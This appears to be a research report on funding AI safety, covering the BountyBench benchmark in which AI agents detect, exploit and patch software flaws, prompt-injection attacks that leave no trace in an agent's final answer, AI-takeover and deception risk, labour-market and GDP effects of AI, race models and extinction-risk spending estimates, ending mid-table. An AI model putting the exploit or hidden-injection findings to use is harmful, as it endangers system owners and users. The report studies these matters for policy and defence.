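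PHP's developers wrote the fixes only once, but every operator of an affected server had to install them. Cross notes that updating WordPress, the popular program for running websites, did not update the PHP underneath it, so a careful site owner could update WordPress and easily believe the problem was solved. Many operators, including the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, took their sites offline while they waited. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had broken into the sites. Within days there was another serious flaw, this time without an emergency fix, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*.

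Installing a security update can easily cost more than finding the flaw it fixes. If updating each of a million servers took an hour of work at $50 an hour, installation would cost $50 million. A programme that pays only for finding flaws can therefore impose large costs on people who had no part in it. But if attackers with similar models were about to find the same flaws, leaving them alone would have delayed those costs only briefly.

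### Putting a price on security work

Companies often pay outsiders rewards, called bug bounties, for reporting security flaws. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used these bounties in *BountyBench* to put a dollar value on what AI agents can do. Open Philanthropy funded the work.

The researchers rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which people had earned between $10 and $30,485. They gave eight AI agents three kinds of task, with up to three attempts at each:

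- To detect a flaw, the agent searched a system without being told what was wrong and had to demonstrate an attack that stopped working once the flaw was fixed.
- To exploit a flaw, it received a description and had to produce a working attack.
- To patch a flaw, it received a description and had to change the code so that the attack failed and the system still worked.

An agent that detected or patched a flaw earned the corresponding bounty. The table shows the results for five of the agents.

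| Agent | Detected | Value | Exploited | Patched | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | $3,720 | 47.5% | 90% | $14,152 |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | $2,400 | 32.5% | 90% | $14,422 |
| Claude Code | 5% | $1,350 | 57.5% | 87.5% | $13,862 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | $1,025 | 67.5% | 60% | $11,285 |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0% | $0 | 37.5% | 35% | $3,216 |

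The dollar values show differences between agents that the percentages do not. Three agents each detected 5% of the flaws, but the flaws one found were worth more than twice as much as another's. Zhang and colleagues give totals of $69,508 for patching and $9,700 for detection. These totals combine all eight agents' earnings on the same flaws, so a company that fixed each flaw once could not have earned that much.

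The models cost little to run. Codex CLI with o3-high, for example, used an estimated $45 of computing on patches worth $14,152. But a company would also have to check the results. If an engineer at $100 an hour spent two hours on each of the 36 successful patches, checking would cost $7,200, about half their value.

A bounty is a poor measure of the harm a flaw could do. Suppose a company pays $1,000 for a report of a flaw that had a 1% chance of leading to a $10 million theft. The expected loss was $100,000, a hundred times the reward. Bounties reflect what companies choose to pay and how many people are willing to search for that amount.

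BountyBench also puts no dollar value on exploitation, because the damage from an attack is harder to estimate. So it cannot show whether the agents would be worth more to defenders or to criminals. The higher scores for patching are only mildly reassuring, since an attacker may need just one working attack, while a defender has to patch every machine.

The detection scores count only flaws that the researchers already knew about, so an agent that found a new one would usually get no credit. A patch could also break something that the tests did not cover. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from early 2025 and current ones are far more capable. The method is still useful, and a funder could repeat it with current models, adding the cost of checking and an estimate of the losses prevented.

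### Why companies pay for security

Security attracts commercial money more easily than verification or validity because the buyer often bears the loss from an attack. A bank whose AI agent sends money to a thief has to cover the loss, and a shop whose website goes down loses sales. Each can compare the price of protection with its own expected losses. This helps explain why investors put hundreds of millions of dollars a year into companies that sell AI security.

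Security incidents are also easier to notice than many other failures. When websites around the world went offline in October, their owners and customers knew at once, but a system that sets slightly wrong drug doses could do so for years before anyone saw a pattern. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, companies and governments were eager to try such models to prepare for attackers with the same abilities, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

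The successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition left no trace in the agent's final answer. The complete record of the agent's actions might reveal them, but it is often too long for people to read. A company that never learns that someone has manipulated its agent has no reason to spend more on preventing it, so demand for protection against the best-hidden attacks is probably too low.

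### What the market leaves out

A buyer of security counts its own losses and may ignore everyone else's. Suppose there is a 1% chance that thieves will steal a developer's model. The theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and cost other people $20 billion through the crimes it made possible. The total expected loss is $210 million, but the developer's share is only $10 million, which limits what it would spend for purely commercial reasons.

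The harm to others may grow as strong hacking models become more widely available. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think these abilities can be kept from malicious people. The models that anyone can download are also poorly protected against attack. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the three open models each resisted the strongest attacker in only 1% of scenarios. People who run such a model on their own computers have to add any further protection themselves, and many will not know how.

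Access to the best defensive tools is uneven too. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as initially limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. The restriction kept the model away from criminals, but it also meant the first to benefit were among the organisations already best able to pay for security. A small hospital benefits when a partner repairs software the hospital uses, but nobody checks the programs that only the hospital relies on.

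Open-source software has a similar problem, because thousands of companies may depend on the same free program and each would benefit if another paid to maintain it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concludes that AI is finding flaws faster than open-source projects can fix them. Fixing them need not be expensive. In May, Anthropic knew of no fix for 1,499 reported flaws. If each took two days of work at $1,000 a day, fixing them all would cost about $3 million, or 3% of the credits Anthropic had offered for finding flaws.

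## Research on AI's economic effects and on the incentive to pay for safety

The 2015 research agenda included economic research on how AI affects jobs, wages, productivity and inequality. Economists also study why companies turn down safety measures that are worth more than they cost. Measuring AI's economic effects helps funders judge how much it is already harming workers. Research on incentives helps predict how much safety research companies will leave for governments and charities to pay for.

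### The 2015 questions today

Russell and colleagues listed four economic topics. The table sets them beside current research.

| Question in 2015 | Research today | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs will machines take over, and in what order? | Records of AI use, ratings of job tasks, employment statistics | Separating AI from other causes |
| Which markets, such as finance and insurance, will AI disrupt? | Business surveys, job openings by industry | Firms can adopt AI without changing much |
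| Which policies would help workers? | Trials of retraining, proposals for creating jobs | Few results so far |
| Is GDP per head still a good measure? | Adjusted productivity figures, studies of investment and imports | None of these measures welfare |

AI companies hold the most direct records of how people use AI at work, and some publish summaries. For example, Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with the company's Claude models to tasks in a US government list of occupations. Such data can show that accountants use Claude to check spreadsheets, but not whether an accounting firm then hired fewer people, and they cover only one company's customers.

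To measure task exposure, researchers list the tasks in each occupation and judge which ones AI could do or speed up. If a clerk has 20 equally important tasks and AI could help with 12 of them, the clerk's exposure is 60%. That could mean the clerk loses the job or gets more done in a day, so researchers compare exposure with what employers do. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, found that a 10-percentage-point increase in exposure went with an 11% drop in demand for entry-level roles and a 7% rise in demand for other roles. Economists at the Canadian bank RBC argue that firms in exposed occupations are giving priority to experienced people rather than cutting junior positions, though the effect on graduates looking for a first job might be much the same.

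Studies of the whole economy have found little effect from AI so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe the labour-market effects as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers. They did most of the analysis in June. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

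Recent American productivity growth is easy to mistake for a technology boom. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that another measure, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, grew by only 0.07%. That measure removes the effects of adding equipment and of working existing staff and machines harder. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that most of the recent productivity improvement began before generative AI spread.

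AI's economic effects have been small so far but could still become large. Carollo and colleagues expect most of the transition to lie ahead, and in July hundreds of economists called for immediate action, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The National Bureau of Economic Research's volume on transformative AI covers a more distant possibility, an economy in which AI can do most of the work people do now. Researchers can't yet test theories about such an economy against employment statistics.

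### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that supports retraining, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). That trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people, rather than to layoffs.

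The gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. If underlying growth had been 0.2 percentage points a year lower after 2019, the expected number of jobs would be about 470,000 lower, and the gap would shrink by nearly a third.

The subtraction also does not identify a cause. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Yet the Burning Glass Institute gave the report a subtitle that begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", which presents AI as the cause. AI is an unlikely cause of the early losses, because white-collar employment was already falling in the spring of 2023, when very few firms used AI. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also dates the start of the decline to well before AI threatened more widespread losses.

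The report's figures on job advertisements are better evidence that AI plays some part. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed. Interest rates could explain some of the difference if they affected the same industries most. The average also includes the unusual hiring of 2021 and 2022.

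More recent data, however, show job openings rising in fields that seem among the most vulnerable to AI. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that total openings rose by 214,000 in October. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, but fell by 56,000 in the rest of the economy. These figures cover only one month, and openings don't always lead to hires. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

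To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar employers that adopted it at different times and see whether hiring fell first at the early adopters. If high interest rates caused the gap, many of the jobs should return when rates fall, but if AI caused it, governments may need to create new ones. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an adviser to three presidents, to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

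### What data centres have added to GDP

Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated how much smaller the American economy would be without the boom in data centres. The answer was about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, started with spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre buildings. By the third quarter of 2026 it was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman then assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which do not add to American GDP:

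*1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%*

Furman used the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the economy to estimate the knock-on effects, such as construction workers spending their wages and the Fed raising interest rates in response. These effects roughly cancelled out, leaving GDP about 0.3% higher and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower. Including the stock market boom that accompanied the construction raised the effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

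The import share matters most. At 90%, the direct addition to GDP would be 0.13%, and at 50% it would be 0.65%. Furman thinks the true share may be above 75%. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) supports that view, because AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth in the third-quarter accounts as AI-related investment added.

People still cite Furman's much larger figure, that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The 92% is a share of growth over six months, whereas the 0.3% is a share of the whole economy. The 92% also includes imported equipment. Furman said at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth from other sources.

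Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods. The 0.3% could be too low for this reason too. Claude ran the simulations under Furman's direction. The Federal Reserve publishes the model's code, so other economists can check the simulations with different assumptions.

Whatever its accuracy, the estimate covers only the building of data centres, not any productivity gained by using AI. It therefore can't be used to judge whether AI makes workers more productive, just as the 1.5 million missing jobs are not evidence that AI replaced anyone.

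The AI boom has probably already widened gaps in wealth, even though its effect on wages is hard to find. According to Furman's figures, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and wealthy households own most shares.

### Who pays for the economics

The first grant round in 2015 was to give less than $1 million to research on AI's economic effects. The UK government now plans to spend about $13 million a year on studying AI's effects on jobs. According to *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor, 2026), Anthropic is offering $200 million to the social sciences. Spread over ten years, that would be $20 million a year, more than the British programme, though only part of it is likely to go to economics.

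Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US has more than $500 million. It will spend the money mainly on education and training, starting in four states, so most of the spending is mitigation. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic recruited three leading academic economists from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia who study AI's effect on jobs. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that the economists will help produce research for decision-makers in government and business, and that some observers worry corporate backing could distort such work.

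The direction of any bias is hard to predict. A company that wants to avoid regulation gains from research showing that few people will lose their jobs, while one that wants to impress investors may gain from showing that its product can do the work of millions. So a gloomy forecast from an AI company is not necessarily more honest than a cheerful one. In September Anthropic set out three scenarios for the American job market, and some of the coverage was alarming, such as *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026).

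Control over data may be a bigger problem than false conclusions. Suppose a company lets its economists run ten studies and publishes the six that suit it. All six could be correct and still give a misleading picture. A funder can reduce this risk by paying for independent access to usage data, and by requiring researchers to register their studies in advance and publish every result.

### Why a firm may refuse a worthwhile measure

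Economists call harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. For example, suppose an AI system could cause a $100 billion loss, and its developer would bear 5% of that, or $5 billion. A safety measure would cut the probability of the loss by 0.1 percentage points.

| | Developer | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected gain from the measure | $5 million | $100 million |
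| Cost of the measure | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net result | −$15 million | +$80 million |

The developer declines the measure, and society loses an expected $80 million. This can happen even if the developer's managers are neither reckless nor mistaken about the danger. A government could change the decision by offering a subsidy of just over $15 million, making the developer liable for more than 20% of the loss, or requiring the measure.

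Research adds a second problem, because other firms can use the results. Suppose ten developers face the same risk and the $20 million pays for a method that any of them could copy. Each would gain $5 million, so all ten would be better off if each contributed $2 million. But a firm that contributes nothing can still copy the method. Economists call such a method a public good and expect private firms to underfund it. The inventor could keep the method secret or charge for it, but then fewer systems would become safer.

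Both problems are worst for research on severe risks, because most of the people who could be harmed are neither customers nor shareholders. Companies have more reason to pay for research that makes their own products more reliable, so a charity that funds it may only replace money a company would have spent anyway. How much society should spend in total has to be calculated separately.

### Races between developers

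The developer in the example had no competitors. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added competitors in a 2016 model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of safety, *s*, is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

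Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 60%, the rival can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting it win. The rival could also overtake by lowering its own safety to just under 50%, which is worth almost 0.5, so it does. The leader has to cut its safety until overtaking no longer pays. With a lead of Δ, that happens at:

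*s = Δ / e (or 100%, if Δ is larger than e)*

Here the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%, so the chance of disaster is 80%, although both teams would prefer a safe victory by either one to a disaster.

Under the formula, a race is less dangerous when the teams dislike each other less. With *e* at 0.1, the leader could choose complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 0.33 with two teams and 0.10 with nine. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up to win. This is a reason to be careful about publishing capability results, but not to hide safety methods.

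The model leaves out much, including regulators. It has one winner and one moment of danger, while real developers release products every few months and can earn large profits in second place. Its percentages are not forecasts. The model is most relevant to developers who believe that whoever builds superhuman AI first will gain a lasting advantage.

Jensen and colleagues (2023) model developers who buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. In their model, when developers are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer only if performance improves faster with scale than safety does. Making compute cheaper for everyone can therefore increase the danger by speeding up the race. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because that developer no longer has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. A government offering this subsidy would have to choose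 the right company and trust it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety once, at the start. The model therefore cannot show a developer relaxing its standards midway, after a competitor's surprise release. The paper also considers a planner who makes the choice for everyone. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes this work as the closest to a separate model of where a single developer's safety compute should come from.

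### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

If safety slowed teams only half as much in the two-team race, the leader could reach a safety level of 40% instead of 20%. Reducing the slowdown helps in that race because the teams cannot choose to build something more dangerous. Real developers can respond by building more dangerous systems, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

Suppose a developer can release either a standard model or a more powerful one. As before, it would bear $5 billion of the $100 billion loss from a disaster. A new safety technique then halves the chance of disaster for both models at no cost.

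| | Profit before losses | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, before | $400 million | 1% | $350 million |
| Powerful model, before | $700 million | 10% | $200 million |
| Standard model, after | $400 million | 0.5% | $375 million |
| Powerful model, after | $700 million | 5% | $450 million |

Before the technique exists, the developer releases the standard model, which has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Afterwards it releases the powerful model, which has a 5% chance. The successful safety research has therefore raised society's expected loss from $1 billion to $5 billion.

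This reversal happens only if the developer bears a small part of the harm, has a much riskier option that is nearly profitable, and gets a technique good enough to make that option attractive but not to make it safe. If the technique cut both risks by 95%, the developer would still switch, but the powerful model would have only a 0.5% chance of disaster, half the original risk. The possibility is therefore a weak argument against safety research in general, but a better one for combining research with limits on what developers may release, so that they cannot offset all the added safety by releasing more dangerous products.

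### What customers, courts and reputation reward

Commercial pressure can also favour safety. In the first worked example, the developer needed another $15 million to make the measure worthwhile. A company with Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion could recover that amount if the measure raised one quarter's sales by about 0.1%, or somewhat more to cover the cost of serving the extra customers. It might be enough for a few large banks to choose the safer model.

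Russell and colleagues quote Weld and Etzioni's old argument that "society will reject autonomous agents" without a credible way to make them safe. On that view, the market for agents depends on safety research. Companies do improve safety where customers would suffer without it. Google's newer models, for example, resist hidden malicious instructions much better than its older ones, and customers who give an agent access to their email have an obvious reason to want that protection. But the improvement does not prove that customers paid for it, and they have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that a stranger might start with the same model.

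Liability can make a developer bear more of the loss it causes. However, a company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and no court could award damages after human extinction. Liability can also discourage a product that makes people safer overall, such as a self-driving car that prevents many deaths but not all. To avoid that, courts would have to compare the product with what people would otherwise have used.

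Reputation affects what AI companies spend. Tiku links their recruitment of philosophers, economists and policy experts to public anxiety and political backlash. Such hiring improves a company's image whether or not it makes the models safer. Reputation would need a stronger influence to make a company keep a promise to delay a profitable model. The developers that weakened their pledges to pause may have decided that the original thresholds were badly chosen. But some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, which is how a leader with a close rival behaves in the race model.

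## Calculating how much should be spent

The home insurance argument left out three numbers: the probability of disaster, the size of the loss, and how far a given sum would lower the probability. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, assigns a value to each in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Jones asks what share of its income a country should give up to make human extinction from AI less likely, so the calculation covers safety in the narrow sense and excludes lesser harms such as fraud.

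Jones notes that during Covid-19 Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount, and Jones uses it only to suggest a scale. The main argument uses the value of a statistical life, the amount governments assign to preventing one death, which is about $10 million in the United States. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's GDP per head of about $86,000. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending at least 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removed the whole risk.

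### The formula and the cautious case

In the model, people divide their income *y* between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*. More mitigation lowers δ, the chance that everyone dies at the end of the period. People choose *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

*u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y*

Here *u(c)* is the satisfaction they get from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β reduces *V* slightly because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good in either use:

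*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV*

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u′(c) × c* turns the left side into *x/c*. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, *x/c* is the same as *s/(1 − s)*, and the right side separates into three factors:

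*s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

- Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious figure is 0.01, so 1% more money would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%.
- Risk is the chance of extinction, which Jones puts at 1% over the next two decades.
- The value of life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, and $10 million is roughly 180 times that.

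The cautious case is then:

*0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%*

Because *s* is small, *s/(1 − s)* is almost the same as *s*, so the best share is also about 1.8%. The same calculation in dollars gives 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person.

This is only a rough guide, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. Finding the best level requires a curve that shows how much risk remains at each level of spending.

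### The results of the full model

Jones assumes that money can remove only half of the risk, and that each year's worth of GDP halves whatever is left of that removable half. If *G* is the number of years' worth of GDP that the country spends, the baseline curve is:

*remaining risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^G)*

Spending one year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The country has ten years to spend before the danger arrives, and the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years, that adds up to 1.58 years' GDP and cuts the risk to 0.67%.

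The table shows how the published answer moves when one input changes and the others stay at their baseline values.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
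| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

A higher risk or a higher value of life always raises the best level of spending, but more effective mitigation can raise or lower it. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best level falls to 12.5% of GDP, because less money is enough. It also falls if that spending would remove only 20%, because the money achieves so little.

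The effectiveness of spending also explains most of the difference between 1.8% and 15.8%. At the baseline optimum, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.275%, 27 times as much as in the cautious case.

The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives an approximate test that multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1, and the baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The result would be 0.6 if mitigation were five times less effective, or 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1%, and in either case the country should spend nothing.

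Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. In the main version, the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100% and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million.

| Version | Average best spending | Runs where the best is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% | 65.1% |
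| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

A government has to choose one budget without knowing which of the 10 million cases it is in, and the average of the best budgets for each case may not be the best choice. The averages also depend on the ranges Jones chose. For example, Jones assumes that the share of the risk that money can remove is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, so 90% is as likely as 10%.

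### A check on the arithmetic

The larger results fail a simple cost-benefit test. By Jones's own figures, eliminating the entire removable half of the risk is worth about 0.6 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that half.

The next table shows the same check in dollars. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a programme is worth its cost if it cuts the chance that everyone dies by more than its cost divided by that sum.

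| Spending | Total cost | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, once | $1 billion | 0.00003 percentage points |
| $1,000 per person (the cautious case) | $340 billion | 0.01 points |
| 1% of GDP a year for ten years | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 points |
| 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years | $49 trillion | 1.4 points |

The last programme would have to cut the risk by more than the 1% that exists.

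The error seems to be that the model counts ten years of spending on mitigation but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The model then gives 15.8% for a risk of 10% within the decade, 8.3% for a risk of 5%, and zero for the baseline risk of 1%. The 8.1% average comes from the same equation and would also fall. Jones was still using that average in January 2026, when Gilson (2026) reported it in an article for Stanford's business school.

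The cautious case still holds if the $1,000 per person is a total. Spread over ten years, that is $34 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP.

A best spending level of zero would depend on the assumed curve relating spending to risk, so it would not show that today's research is wasteful. On that curve, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only about one in nine million, but it would need to lower it by one in 3.4 million to break even. Real research could easily start with cheap improvements and become less productive later, in which case the first few billion dollars would be well worth spending even if the first few trillion were not.

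### Where the risk estimates come from

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The survey used three wordings of this question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% or 10% for each.

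The mean is higher than the median because a minority of the researchers gave very high answers. The mean is the better number for calculating expected loss, if one considers every respondent equally credible. Neither figure is comparable with Jones's 1%, which applies to a single decade. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. They estimated that if organisations and governments continued their existing practices, 18 of 24 kinds of risk would each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

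These figures cannot go into Jones's formula either, because they include catastrophes far smaller than extinction. A million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The 24 risks also cannot be added together, because some harms could be counted twice. An AI-designed weapon, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI depend heavily on who gives them. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%, according to a list in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026). Specialists in the subject give a figure roughly ten times as high (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). People who came to a public event at Harvard about the risk gave an average of 50.5% before it began, though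 most of them had presumably come because they were already worried.

Individual researchers differ even more. Roman Yampolskiy estimates 99% and Yann LeCun effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Growiec and Prettner summarise that survey as finding two camps, which see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Experts also differed in how familiar they were with the main ideas in AI safety. More data about current models may not settle this kind of disagreement.

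In the study of language models, 241 models were asked the 2023 question. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates vary less than people's do, but the models were trained on much of the same human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### Why nobody has measured effectiveness

The effect of AI safety research on extinction risk cannot be measured the way doctors measure a drug's effect, by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. There is no comparison group, and there are no earlier cases. If the next decade passes without disaster, nobody will be able to tell whether the research prevented one or whether none was coming.

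Researchers can measure smaller effects, such as whether a training method makes a model less likely to deceive its users. To estimate how much that changes the chance of extinction, they also have to guess whether developers will adopt the method, whether it will keep working on more capable models, and whether the deception it prevents is of a kind that could have led to disaster. The errors in these guesses multiply when they are combined into one estimate.

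Saeri and colleagues come closest to an estimate. They asked their panel to judge the same 24 risks again, assuming that the world adopts pragmatic mitigations. The number of risks that the panel gave a more than 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%. But Saeri and colleagues did not estimate what the mitigations would cost, so the reduction in risk per dollar cannot be calculated.

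The break-even figures let a funder ask whether $1 billion of research plausibly lowers the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million, instead of estimating exactly what it achieves. If the risk is 1%, that means removing 0.003% of it. This seems easy to achieve, though intuition is unreliable with numbers this small. The research could even increase the risk if it produces a technique that leads a developer to release a much more powerful model, as in the earlier example of the standard and powerful models.

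### Growiec and Prettner: what a perfect cure would be worth

Growiec and Prettner (2025) call underinvestment in safety research "colossal". They calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk that AI kills everyone. In one scenario, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone as soon as it takes over the world's main decisions, and a further 1% chance of doing so 50 years later. They conclude that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid even these risks. With an immediate risk of 10%, their central figure is 87.5% of consumption.

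Such large shares are less surprising given the model's assumption that safe AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year in the central case. With the two 1% risks, people would give up about 25% of consumption, which would return their consumption to roughly its level a year earlier.

However, the paper puts a value on a perfect cure, which isn't available. A patient might pay $50,000 for a certain cure and still be right to refuse a $5,000 treatment that hardly ever works. Jones at least tries to account for how much the spending can achieve.

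Growiec and Prettner break the overall risk into steps: powerful AI arrives, it takes over, and it then has the wrong goals or cannot be corrected later. They calculate willingness to pay from the moment of takeover, so they assume the first two steps are certain. They nonetheless present the 10% result as holding even for LeCun's very low estimate. Someone who held LeCun's view today would pay far less than 10%, because in the paper's own illustration of that view, the chance that AI arrives and takes over is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, and the overall risk is about 0.01%.

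The paper also considers not building the technology. With the degree of caution its authors think is realistic, society should develop such AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If the risk is higher and delay is possible, waiting may be better than any research budget.

### Shulman and Thornley: ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Some philosophers argue for reducing existential risk mainly because extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think this argument goes too far for a democratic government, since it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They show that governments could justify spending far more than they do now even without counting future generations.

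Their example is a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
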